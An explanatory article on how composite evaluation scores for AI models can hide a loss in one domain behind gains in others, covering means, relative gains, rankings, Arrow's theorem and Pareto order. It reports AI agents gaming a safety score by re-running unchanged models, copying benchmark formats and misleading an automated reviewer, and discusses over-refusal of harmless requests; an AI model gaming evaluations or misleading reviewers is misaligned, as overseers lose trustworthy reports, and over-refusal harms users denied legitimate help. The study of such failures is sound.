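# Designing evaluation scores that cannot be gamed by trading one domain against another

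## What a composite score is and how a gain in one domain can hide a loss in another

A composite score is a single number that summarizes how a model did on several separate tests. AI developers use such scores to compare models, to choose between training methods, and sometimes as the target that an automated search tries to raise. Much of the vocabulary comes from statisticians, who have built similar scores for countries for decades, such as the UN's Human Development Index. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) defines a composite indicator as a function that takes a unit's results on several criteria and returns one overall score. The function's designer has to decide, among other things, how far a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another.

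### The basic terms

A *domain* is any part of an evaluation that has its own score, such as a task, a group of examples, a data source or a type of behaviour. A model's *score vector* lists its domain scores in a fixed order. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns one score vector into a single number, or several into a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the prevailing rule in benchmarking. For example, the overall score in *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, is the plain mean of six occupational domain scores, so human resources, with 11 tasks, counts as much as procurement, with 23.

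Evaluators measure gains and losses against a *baseline* model, usually the model as it was before training. A *regression* (not the statistical method) is a fall below the baseline in some domain or on some test item. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use a scale on which the untrained model scores 0, a perfect result scores 1, and a negative score indicates a regression.

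*Compensation* is the property of a rule that lets a gain in one domain make up for a loss in another. A review of wellbeing indices by da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, sorts rules by the rate of exchange they set:

- Under a fully compensatory rule the rate is constant. The arithmetic mean works this way: a hundredth lost anywhere costs exactly what a hundredth gained anywhere else brings in.
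- Under a partially compensatory rule the rate gets worse as a domain falls, so each further loss takes a larger gain to repay.
- Under a non-compensatory rule no improvement elsewhere can lift the score above what the limiting domain allows.

They give the example of two countries, each scored on two indicators. One country scores 0.5 on both, and the other scores 1.0 on one and 0.0 on the other. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, so they rank equally.

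### Three fields that needed a combined score

Domain generalization studies how to train a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source it wasn't trained on. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns dogs from cartoons, sketches and paintings and should then recognise them in real-world images. Researchers usually leave each source out of training in turn and test on it, so each method has several test results, which must be combined into one figure to compare two methods.

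Multi-task learning trains one model for several tasks at once, so researchers need a combined score to tell whether sharing the model improved performance overall. Often, some of the tasks don't benefit. *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (Maninis, Radosavovic and Kokkinos, 2019) describes an earlier network in which improving the estimates of surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces) made object detection worse.

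In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another. Learning a new task can severely degrade its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so evaluation should use a score that covers both. Most of the work surveyed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) reported only the average over all tasks.

Averages of this kind hide losses in practice. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound under four operating conditions, holding out each condition in turn for testing. Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 69.90%, and a specialised method called NEL averaged 70.55%. But in the second condition NEL scored 80.50%, 3.42 points below ordinary training's 83.92%. A gain of 4.72 points in the first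 condition, the hardest of the four, more than offset that loss in the average. These differences are small and averaged over a few training runs, so some of the drop may be chance.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) re-examines a test of general intelligence with ten domains, where the mean hides a much larger weakness. GPT-5 averaged 58% on that test but scored 0% for storing long-term memories.

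Infinitely many combinations of domain scores share any given mean, except the lowest and highest possible means, so a reader who has only the mean cannot tell which combination produced it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore recommends that evaluators publish results at whatever resolution the later claim will need. This helps readers, but it helps less when someone has to pick a winner or when an automated search can optimize only one number.

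### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented; no real model produced them. A developer has a language model and wants to make it safer. The evaluation has four domains, each scored from 0 to 1 as the share of test items the model handles well:

- honesty: the model does not state what it has reason to think false;
- resistance to flattery: it keeps to a correct answer when the user believes something else;
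- jailbreak refusal: it turns down harmful requests that someone has disguised to get past its training;
- compliance with harmless requests: it helps when there is no reason not to.

Three training methods compete.

| | Honesty | Resistance to flattery | Jailbreak refusal | Harmless requests | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Method A | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.730 |
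| Method B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.758 |
| Method C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.645 |

Method A brings a moderate, even gain in the three weak domains and costs 0.02 in the strong one.

Method B makes the model refuse too much, a fault usually called *over-refusal*. The model now refuses or otherwise fails 55 of every 100 harmless requests, compared with 10 for the baseline. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a prompt that triggers over-refusal. It is an ordinary programming question with an alarming verb.

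Method C *levels down*, meaning that it greatly lowers the model's score in its strongest domain and slightly raises its scores in the weakest ones, so the model ends up about equally mediocre at everything.

B ranks first by arithmetic mean. It gains 0.25, 0.15 and 0.38 in the three safety domains, a total of 0.78, and loses 0.45 on harmless requests. The net gain of 0.33 raises the mean across the four domains by about 0.08. A developer who selects on the mean will therefore choose B, even though it fails more than half of harmless requests and few developers would want to ship it.

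### Trades, leaked tests and luck

B's result is a *trade*, a change that raises at least one domain's score and lowers at least one other's. A scoring rule rewards a trade when the trade raises the composite score. Trades are distinct from two other ways of getting a high score, which need largely different remedies.

In a trade, every number in the score vector is accurate. B really does refuse 98% of jailbreaks and fail most harmless requests. The problem is the aggregation rule, and a different rule can fix it. If a developer trains on the test data, however, the numbers themselves overstate how the model would do on fresh items. No aggregation rule can correct that, but hiding the test items helps.

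Luck can also raise a score. Every test has some random error, so a developer can get a higher score by submitting the same model many times and keeping the best result. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 20 submissions is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. Rerunning the test on the winning submission removes most of this inflation.

Chen and colleagues counted how often the last two occur. They had AI agents search for training methods that raise a composite safety score, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent re-ran an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it built training data that copied the benchmark's format. Eight involved misleading the automated reviewer, and the groups overlap. None of these categories is a trade between domains. A method like B breaks no rule and conceals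 nothing, so a monitor for cheating would not be expected to flag it. Designers who object to the trade have to design the score to discourage it.

### A strictly rising score always rewards some trade

The natural next step is to look for a better rule than the mean. Two elementary facts limit what any such rule can do.

Suppose a score is continuous (small changes in the domains make small changes in the score) and strictly increases whenever one domain rises and the others stay fixed. Both properties sound like minimum requirements, and the arithmetic mean has both. If we hold all but two domains fixed, the score is a function f(s, t) of those two.

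1. Start from a model at (s, t), with some room for s to rise and for t to fall.
2. Raise the first domain by some amount a. The score rises strictly, so f(s + a, t) is greater than f(s, t). Call the difference g.
3. Lower the second domain by an amount b. By continuity, if b is small enough, the score drops by less than g.
4. So f(s + a, t − b) is still greater than f(s, t). The model is worse in the second domain than at the start, and its score is higher.

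The argument works for any pair of domains and any starting point where the first domain can rise and the second can fall. How large a loss b the gain a can hide depends on the scoring rule. Under the equally weighted arithmetic mean, b can be any amount less than a. Weights change that limit, and a partially compensatory rule lowers it as the second domain gets worse, but no continuous, strictly increasing rule reduces it to zero. Someone optimising the score can also repeat the trade as long as the first domain has room to rise.

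A designer can avoid this argument by dropping the requirement that the score rise whenever any domain improves, for instance by scoring a model only on its weakest domain. The designer can also give up continuity by using a hard cut-off. Both approaches are common in practice, but the next result applies to them too.

### A score that rewards no trade is constant

To rule out trades entirely, a designer would have to require that the score rank one vector above another only if the first is at least as good in every domain. This time, we don't assume that the score is continuous or strictly increasing.

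If x and y are any two vectors in the interior of the score space, their domain scores all lie strictly between 0 and 1, so there is a third vector z that is lower than both in the first domain and higher than both in the second. The composite score may not rank z above x, because x is better in the first domain, and it may not rank x above z, because z is better in the second. Since the composite score is a number, x and z must tie. By the same reasoning, y and z tie, so x and y have the same composite score. Since x and y were any two interior vectors, the composite score is constant throughout the interior.

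A numerical example shows how absurd this result is. Let x be the baseline of the invented example, (0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.90), and let y be a far better model, (0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95). Let z be (0.50, 0.95, 0.70, 0.70), which has less honesty and more resistance to flattery than either. Under a score that rewards no trade, z must tie with both x and y, so x and y also tie with each other. The score therefore gives y no credit for improving in all four domains. Only the vectors that are perfect in every domain or zero in every domain can avoid this tie.

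Weak Pareto, a condition that Gordienko and colleagues take from voting theory, requires the overall ranking to place one model above another whenever every criterion does. This is easy to satisfy, and the arithmetic mean satisfies it. But the mean fails the reverse requirement, which allows the overall ranking to place one model above another *only* if no criterion ranks them the opposite way.

### What a usable rule can forbid

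So a rule that ranks every pair of models, and isn't constant, rewards some trades. Its designer can still choose which ones to forbid.

One option is to forbid trades that take a domain below a floor, by ranking any model with a domain under the floor below every model that clears it in every domain. This rule still allows trades above the floor. It also rewards some trades that lift a weak domain and lower a strong one. A method that lifts a failing domain just over the floor moves up the ranking, even if it causes a large loss in a domain that was far enough above the floor to stay above it.

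Another option is to forbid trades relative to one fixed baseline, so that no model ranks above the baseline unless it is at least as good in every domain. The score doesn't have to be constant in this case, because the argument above needs the guarantee to hold for all pairs, and here it covers only comparisons with the baseline. This option has much the same drawback as a floor. When two models both improve on the baseline in every domain, a gain in one domain can still offset a loss in another, and the rule may well prefer the more lopsided model.

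Both choices also work only on domains that someone has put into the vector.

### The Pareto order

The remaining option is to forbid all trades between domains, which leaves some pairs of models unranked. This is the *Pareto order*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One model ranks above another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. Models with identical scores in every domain tie, and all other pairs are unranked. A step up in this order is called a Pareto improvement. Wang (2025), in *Robust Metric Aggregation for Foundation Models*, criticizes weighted sums for failing, among other faults, to distinguish a Pareto improvement from a change that lowers some scores.

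The four invented models make six pairs, and the Pareto order ranks only one of them, placing A above C. The other five pairs are unranked. A is not ranked above the baseline because it scored 0.02 lower on harmless requests. On a test of 200 items, the standard error of a score near 0.90 is about 0.02, so a difference of this size could easily be noise.

The more domains a benchmark covers, the less likely it is that one of two models is better in all of them. If the two models' scores were independent in each of n domains, with no ties, the chance would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in eight for four domains and one in 512 for ten. Real scores often rise and fall together, which makes the chance higher, but it still shrinks as domains are added. People who run benchmarks generally want a winner, and *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on benchmarks for optimisation algorithms, notes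 that established schemes usually aim for one complete ranking.

Real safety scores show which models the Pareto order can and can't rank against each other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts) in 21 open-weight models. The table below gives the scores of five of them on one benchmark, and lower is better in both columns.

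| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen ranks above Llama, and both rank above Airavata, which often refuses requests but still complies with many harmful ones. DeepSeek ranks neither above nor below any of the other four models. It almost never refuses harmless requests, so it cannot rank below a model that refuses them slightly more often, no matter how many harmful requests it complies with.

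Across all 21 models, the two failures are nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.03). This is some evidence that a model can improve on both, but it is weaker than it looks because it compares models from different developers. It doesn't show what happens when one developer trains a single model harder to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes over-refusal as a side effect that may well follow from such training.

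The Pareto order also leaves Qwen and Falcon unranked, which seems too cautious. Falcon's rate of harmful compliance is 0.16 percentage points lower than Qwen's, but its over-refusal rate is nearly nine points higher. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that judgments of harmful compliance varied substantially with the AI model that did the judging, so the 0.16-point difference might not hold with a different judge. Most people choosing between the two would probably take Qwen. To write that preference into a rule, they would have to specify how much extra over-refusal they would accept to reduce harmful compliance by one point, and that rule would again reward trading one for the other.

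## Averages, relative gains and rankings in multi-task evaluation

In an arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in one domain offsets a one-point loss in another, unless the developer weights the domains differently. If honesty has a weight of 0.4 and jailbreak refusal a weight of 0.1, a one-point gain in honesty offsets a four-point loss in jailbreak refusal.

### What the arithmetic mean assumes

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) connect averaging to utilitarian ideas in economics, where a society tries to maximise the sum of its members' welfare. A benchmark's domains correspond to those members. Adding up their scores makes sense only if each score measures how much good the model does in that domain, and if a unit of good in one domain equals a unit in any other. Rofin and colleagues also question whether a benchmark should let a high score in one domain make up for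 a low score in another.

Domains can fail the second condition even when they all use a scale from 0 to 1. An improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 halves a model's failures, while one from 0.50 to 0.51 removes one failure in fifty, but both raise the mean by the same amount. A domain with a wider spread of scores also has more influence on the ranking. If all the models score between 0.88 and 0.92 in one domain and between 0.20 and 0.90 in another, the second domain largely determines the ranking, regardless of its importance.

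Sometimes the scores don't share a unit. Maninis and colleagues trained one network for five image tasks. Four had scores for which higher is better. The fifth, surface normals, used average error in degrees, for which lower is better, so the five raw scores can't sensibly be averaged.

### Average relative change against a baseline

Their solution was to compare the shared network with five separate networks, each trained for a single task, and to average the relative changes. Multi-task researchers call this measure Δm and still use it widely:

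Δm = (1/T) × Σᵢ (−1)^(lᵢ) × (mᵢ − bᵢ) / bᵢ

Here T is the number of tasks, mᵢ is the multi-task model's result on task i, and bᵢ is the baseline's result on the same task. In the sign term (−1)^(lᵢ), the exponent lᵢ is 1 if lower is better on task i, as with errors, and 0 otherwise, so an improvement always counts as positive.

In the simplest version of their experiment, sharing one network made performance worse on every task. Scores fell by 2.9% on edge detection, 7.3% on semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of object it shows), 5.3% on labelling human body parts and 3.2% on saliency (finding what stands out in an image). The error on surface normals rose by 14.4%. These changes average to a Δm of −6.6%, and surface normals account for over two-fifths of it.

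Readers have to check the sign in each paper. Maninis and colleagues print this result as 6.62 in their tables, because there they count drops as positive. Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone*, build the reversed sign into the formula itself. With gains counted as positive, the three invented training methods come out like this:

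| | Honesty | Resistance to flattery | Jailbreak refusal | Harmless requests | Δm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +13.3% | +11.7% | +15.0% | −2.2% | +9.4% |
| Method B | +41.7% | +25.0% | +63.3% | −50.0% | +20.0% |
| Method C | +6.7% | +6.7% | +6.7% | −26.7% | −1.7% |

B, the method that over-refuses, wins again under Δm, and by a wider margin. Its improvement over the baseline is more than twice A's, compared with one and a half times A's under the arithmetic mean.

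This happens because, when higher is better in every domain, Δm is a weighted sum of the scores, minus 1, and the weight of domain i is 1/(T × bᵢ). A point on harmless requests, where the baseline scored 0.90 and the model had the most to lose, therefore counts only two-thirds as much as a point in a domain where the baseline scored 0.60. B could fail every harmless request and still have a Δm of +7.5%. The arithmetic mean would at least put such a model below the baseline, at 0.645 against 0.675.

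This happens because a relative loss can't exceed 100%, while a relative gain from a low baseline can be several hundred percent. For error rates, the gain can't exceed 100%, which is reached when the error falls to zero, but the loss can be far larger. The ranking can therefore depend on whether a developer records successes or failures. Suppose the evaluation records harmless requests as a failure rate, which is how Al Hasan and Biswas reported over-refusal. B's failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.55, a relative loss of 450%. Its Δm is now −80%, C's is −55%, and A's is +5%, so A ranks first by a wide margin even though no model has changed.

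Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, report a case in which one error metric dominated the average. They trained networks to segment street scenes and estimate depth at the same time. With equal task weights, segmentation was slightly better than with separate networks, but the relative error in depth rose from 24.5 to 76.7. Δm fell by 59.9%, and the relative depth error accounts for about 53 points of that fall. Δm revealed the loss in depth, but it would have been far less sensitive to a similar collapse in segmentation, because each of the two segmentation metrics can fall by at most 100%.

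### What inflates a relative gain

Low baselines can inflate Δm even when higher is better on every metric. In *MultiTab*, Sinodinos, Wei and Armanfard (2025) tested a model on simulated particle collisions, with one classification task and seven physical quantities to predict. The score for each quantity is explained variance, the share of its variation that the predictions account for. The model's score rose from 32.42% to 33.63% on one quantity, which counts as +3.7% in Δm, and fell from 99.19% to 97.96% on another, which counts as −1.2%. The changes are almost equal in percentage points, but the gain counts about three times as much. One could argue that the loss matters more, since the unexplained share of the second quantity's variation grew two and a half times, from 0.81% to 2.04%.

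The model's Δm on the eight tasks was +1.23%, and the two tasks with the lowest baselines supplied about two-thirds of the net gain. For a given absolute change, the relative change grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. In Fourati's re-examination, GPT-5 scored 0% for storing long-term memories, so that score couldn't serve as a baseline.

Tasks that are easy to improve can also dominate an average. Maninis and colleagues reported that their full method improved on separate networks by an average of 1.2% across four indoor-scene tasks. Depth error fell by 6.6%, while segmentation got 2.0% worse and the other two tasks barely changed. Without depth, the average would not have improved.

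A task with several metrics may count several times. Hassanpour and colleagues compare fourteen multi-task methods on a similar set of indoor scenes with three tasks. Their formula describes an average over tasks, but the published figures match an average over nine metrics, of which two belong to segmentation, two to depth and five to surface normals. Averaging within each task first, and then across the three tasks, reverses the top two methods:

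| | Segmentation | Depth | Surface normals | Δm over nine metrics | Δm over three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConicGrad | +1.7% | +21.9% | −0.2% | +5.1% | +7.8% |
| SDMGrad | +4.5% | +23.8% | −2.6% | +4.8% | +8.6% |

ConicGrad, the method the paper proposes, wins only if surface normals count for five-ninths of the total. That weighting has some merit because it makes the loss on surface normals harder to hide. But counting metrics is an odd way to set a weight, since their number mostly reflects how researchers in each field like to report results.

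Four of the fourteen methods, including SDMGrad, had a positive Δm although they were worse than separate networks on all five surface-normal metrics, which make up more than half of the nine metrics. All fourteen beat the baseline on both depth metrics, by 8% to 25%, and these gains offset the losses elsewhere.

Such a uniform gain may mean that depth benefits from being learned alongside the other tasks, or that the separate depth network was badly tuned, in which case any competent method would beat it. If the baseline scores 5% less than it would with proper tuning, a method that only matches a properly tuned baseline shows a gain of 5.3%. If the shortfall is the same in every task, all methods' scores rise together and their ranking stays the same, but a shortfall in only one task also gives that task extra weight, which can change the ranking.

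For their survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020) searched over twelve combinations of optimiser, batch size and learning rate so that every model was tuned about equally. They also note that Δm doesn't account for how much a result varies with those settings. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and attribute most of the contradictory rankings in earlier work to the lack of such tuning. In one of their searches, which tried fixed task weights on a three-task problem, only three of 108 runs beat the single-task baseline. Their set-up differed from Hassanpour's, so this result doesn't show whether Hassanpour's depth baseline was weak, but it does suggest that a well-tuned baseline is hard to beat.

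Kirchdorfer and colleagues used SegNet for all their single-task baselines on street scenes, including those they compared with multi-task models built on pretrained ResNets. In those comparisons, Δm mixes the effect of a better network with the effect of learning tasks together. Maninis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same underlying network for the single-task and multi-task models.

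### Merging benchmarks into one capability scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, doesn't need a baseline model. It uses a statistical method from school testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, each model has a single capability C, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method fits all these values together so that the expected scores match the known scores as closely as possible. The index can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks. This approach is reasonable when models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence in *Beyond Arrow* that benchmark results are sometimes nearly one-dimensional in this way.

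A model that is strong everywhere except in one domain doesn't fit on such a scale. The procedure finds a compromise value of C, and the collapse remains as a fitting error that someone who reads only the index won't see. For example, suppose ten benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, and a model scores 0.80 on nine of them and 0.20 on the tenth. A least-squares fit gives it the same capability as a model that scores 0.74 on all ten. In this simple case the index ranks models exactly as the arithmetic mean does. With unequal slopes and difficulties, some benchmarks affect C more than others, but gains on several can still offset a loss on one. If nobody runs the tenth benchmark, the collapse doesn't lower the index at all.

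### Rules that use only the order of the models

Another response to incomparable units is to discard the sizes of the scores and keep only which model beat which in each domain. Four rules of this kind are common:

- *Mean rank* averages a model's places across the domains, with 1 as the best.
- The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 1781, gives a model one point for each model below it in a domain, and adds up the points.
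- *Mean win rate* is the share of the other models that a model beats in a domain, averaged over domains.
- *Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time and prefers the one that wins in more domains.

The first three always produce the same order if there are no ties. With n models and T domains, the Borda count equals T × (n − mean rank), and dividing it by T × (n − 1) gives the mean win rate. In the invented example:

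| | Honesty | Resistance to flattery | Jailbreak refusal | Harmless requests | Mean rank | Borda count | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 9 | 75% |
| Method A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 8 | 67% |
| Method C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 4 | 33% |
| Baseline | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 | 25% |

Pairwise majority gives the same order. B beats each of the other three by three domains to one.

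B is already last on harmless requests, so its mean rank would stay at 1.75 even if it refused all of them. In this respect rankings are worse than the arithmetic mean, which would put B below the baseline if it refused enough of them. Rankings also reward levelling down in this example. C ranks above the baseline because it leads by 0.04 in three domains, and its loss of 0.24 in the fourth counts as only one defeat. Under pairwise majority, a model that scored 0.01 more than the baseline in three domains and zero in the fourth would still beat the baseline.

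Under these rules, the penalty for a drop in score depends on how many models have scores between the old score and the new one. On a leaderboard with thousands of entries, a one-point drop could move a model down hundreds of places if many models have similar scores. A far larger drop has no effect if the model is already last or if no other model's score falls in between.

The street-scene results in Hassanpour's comparison include a case much like B. NashMTL came first among the fourteen multi-task methods on three of the four metrics and seventh on the last, the relative error in depth, where it was 26% worse than separate networks. It had the best mean rank, 2.5, but came third by Δm, behind two methods with smaller depth errors. Mean rank and Δm can therefore rank different methods first, and here Δm penalized the large loss more.

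Rofin and colleagues include a "threshold" rule that is stricter about bad results. It ranks models first by how often they come last, and breaks ties by how often they finish in the bottom two places, then the bottom three, and so on. It would choose A in the invented example, because A and C never come last and A is ahead of C everywhere. But whether a model comes last depends on which other models are included. B would no longer be last on harmless requests if someone added a model that refused even more of them.

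### Adding a model can reverse the order of two others

When a developer uses mean rank, the choice between A and B also depends on which other models are on the list. If someone adds two models that are each slightly weaker than C in every domain, both still score above B on harmless requests. B falls from fourth place to sixth there, and its mean rank becomes 2.25. A's mean rank stays at 2.00, so A now wins.

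Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects covered by MMLU, a set of exam questions. They used results published by HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project for language models, and ranked models by accuracy, response time and length of output, with shorter output counted as better. On high-school world history, adding a version of Llama-2 to a list of fifteen models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. Llama-2 was less accurate than all fifteen, but it reversed the order of these two models because it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5.

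Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of two others when each task is treated as a voter. They started with two random systems from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, then added others one at a time, up to 30, and counted the changes in the order of the first two. Over 50 repetitions, the order changed an average of about eight times per run under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by its pairwise majority wins minus its losses. It never changed under the arithmetic mean, because a system's mean doesn't depend on the other systems.

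Pairwise majority also compares two models without looking at a third, but its results can form a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking agrees with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles, each involving three models and three metrics, in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

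### Arrow's theorem

These flaws are connected. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all of them. In benchmarking terms, suppose there are at least three models and at least two domains, and the rule must return one complete ranking without circles for every possible combination of domain rankings. Then it can't meet all three of these conditions:

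- If every domain places one model above another, so does the overall ranking (weak Pareto).
- No single domain always decides the overall ranking (non-dictatorship).
- The order of two models depends only on how each domain orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Mean rank, the Borda count and mean win rate fail the third condition. Pairwise majority meets all three but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the sizes of the scores and requires them to be comparable.

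How serious this problem is for a given benchmark depends on how much its domains disagree, which Arrow's theorem doesn't measure. If model A beats model B in every domain, A has the better mean rank whichever other models are included. Adding or removing other models can reverse their order only if some domains favor A and others favor B. Zhang and Hardt (2024), as described by Gordienko and colleagues, found a trade-off in multi-task benchmarks between diversity, meaning how much the tasks' rankings disagree, and the stability of the overall ranking under irrelevant changes. Trading one domain against another shows up as a disagreement between them, so a benchmark that can reveal trades is also likely to have unstable rankings under rank-based rules.

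### When the domains agree enough for a coherent ranking

*Beyond Arrow* tries to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by dropping the requirement that the rule work for every possible combination of rankings. The metrics rank the models separately for each subject, and pairwise majority combines their rankings. Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, each of which guarantees a ranking that has no cycles and meets Arrow's other requirements. The first two conditions require an odd number of metrics.

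Under *single-peakedness*, the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric has a peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. A line from small models to large ones might work, with speed peaking at the small end and accuracy further along. Under *group separability*, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which group ranks higher. The last condition, *distance restriction to degree 1*, requires near-unanimity, with any two metrics disagreeing about at most one pair of models.

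They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. At least one of the conditions held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations, but the result depended heavily on the metrics. When all the metrics were variants of accuracy, single-peakedness held in every subject for 99.0% of combinations. When at least one metric measured time or length, this fell to 33.1%. On another collection, OpenML, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, although pairwise majority still gave a coherent ranking on 40. The guarantee therefore applies most often when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when a combined score is least likely to hide anything.

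A coherent ranking can still reward trading one domain against another. The invented example meets the group separability condition. The theorem also requires an odd number of domains and the example has four, but no two models tie, so pairwise majority still gives a coherent ranking: B, A, C, baseline. This ranking has no cycles, and the order of any two models doesn't depend on which others are included, but B comes first even though it fails 55% of harmless requests.

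### How many datasets a developer has to cheat on

Rankings may have an advantage against a different problem, training on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer must train on to bring a given model to the top. They treated this as a form of bribery in an election, where each dataset is a voter and training on it moves the developer's model up in that voter's ranking.

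They used two public leaderboards. One was HELM's MMLU table, with 22 models and 57 subjects. The other was the Open LLM Leaderboard's table for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models. They took each model in turn as the cheat, set its score to a perfect 1 on every dataset it trained on, left all other scores alone, and computed the smallest number of datasets that would put it first. The medians across models were:

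| | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the arithmetic mean, the cheat does best by training first on the datasets where its model is furthest from a perfect score, and continuing until the gains cover its total deficit to the leader. A perfect score on a dataset where the leader has 0.70 puts the cheat 0.30 ahead there, which offsets deficits on datasets it hasn't trained on. Mean win rate allows much less of this. If the leader already beats nearly every other model on a dataset, first place there gives the cheat a win rate only slightly above the leader's, so the cheat has to win on almost every dataset.

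Training on the honesty test alone would raise the invented baseline's mean from 0.675 to 0.775, above B's, but the baseline would have to train on two tests to get the best mean rank.

The medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top, and a competitive model needs to train on fewer datasets. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer was enough for 14% of models under the arithmetic mean and 5% under mean win rate, but these shares are very uncertain because there were only 22 models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was about 1% or less under every rule, and slightly lower for pairwise majority (0.33%) than for mean win rate (0.49%). The advantage of mean win rate is clearest for the models least likely to win honestly. Finding the smallest set of datasets under the Borda count or mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every possible leaderboard.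 This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the real cases exactly.

Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on some datasets never lowers the model's score on the others. They say that this favours the developer, and that in reality leaked data may make a model worse at other tasks. Because of this assumption, their experiment contains no trades. It measures how widely a model must gain to reach the top, but it doesn't test what happens when the model also loses something. The resistance of mean win rate to this kind of cheating is therefore no evidence that it resists trades. Method B comes first because it gains in three domains out of four, and mean win rate rewards broad gains.

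According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's designers first chose mean win rate because HELM's scenarios use metrics with different scales, and averaging those is a problem. In 2025 they used the mean score for a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, explaining that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and is sensitive to small variations in the scenario scores. Unlike win rate, the mean takes the size of a loss into account. B still wins on the mean with 0.45 on harmless requests, but if that score fell to 0.30, its mean would drop to 0.720 and A would overtake it.

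## Worst-group accuracy and other scores set by the weakest domain

B, the over-refusing method, does well under means and rankings because its gains in three domains make up for its collapse in one. It comes last if the developer scores each model only by its weakest domain. The best-known such score is worst-group accuracy, which comes from research on image and text classifiers.

### Groups formed from a label and a misleading attribute

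Waterbirds is a dataset of images made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Researchers call such a link between the label and an irrelevant attribute a *spurious correlation*.

The label (waterbird or landbird) and the attribute (water or land background) divide the images into four groups of very unequal size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,795 training images, of which 73% are landbirds on land and only 56 (1.2%) are waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of the training images right and every waterbird on land wrong.

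To find the worst-group accuracy (WGA), an evaluator computes the accuracy in each group separately and takes the lowest:

WGA = min over groups g of (correct answers in g) / (test items in g)

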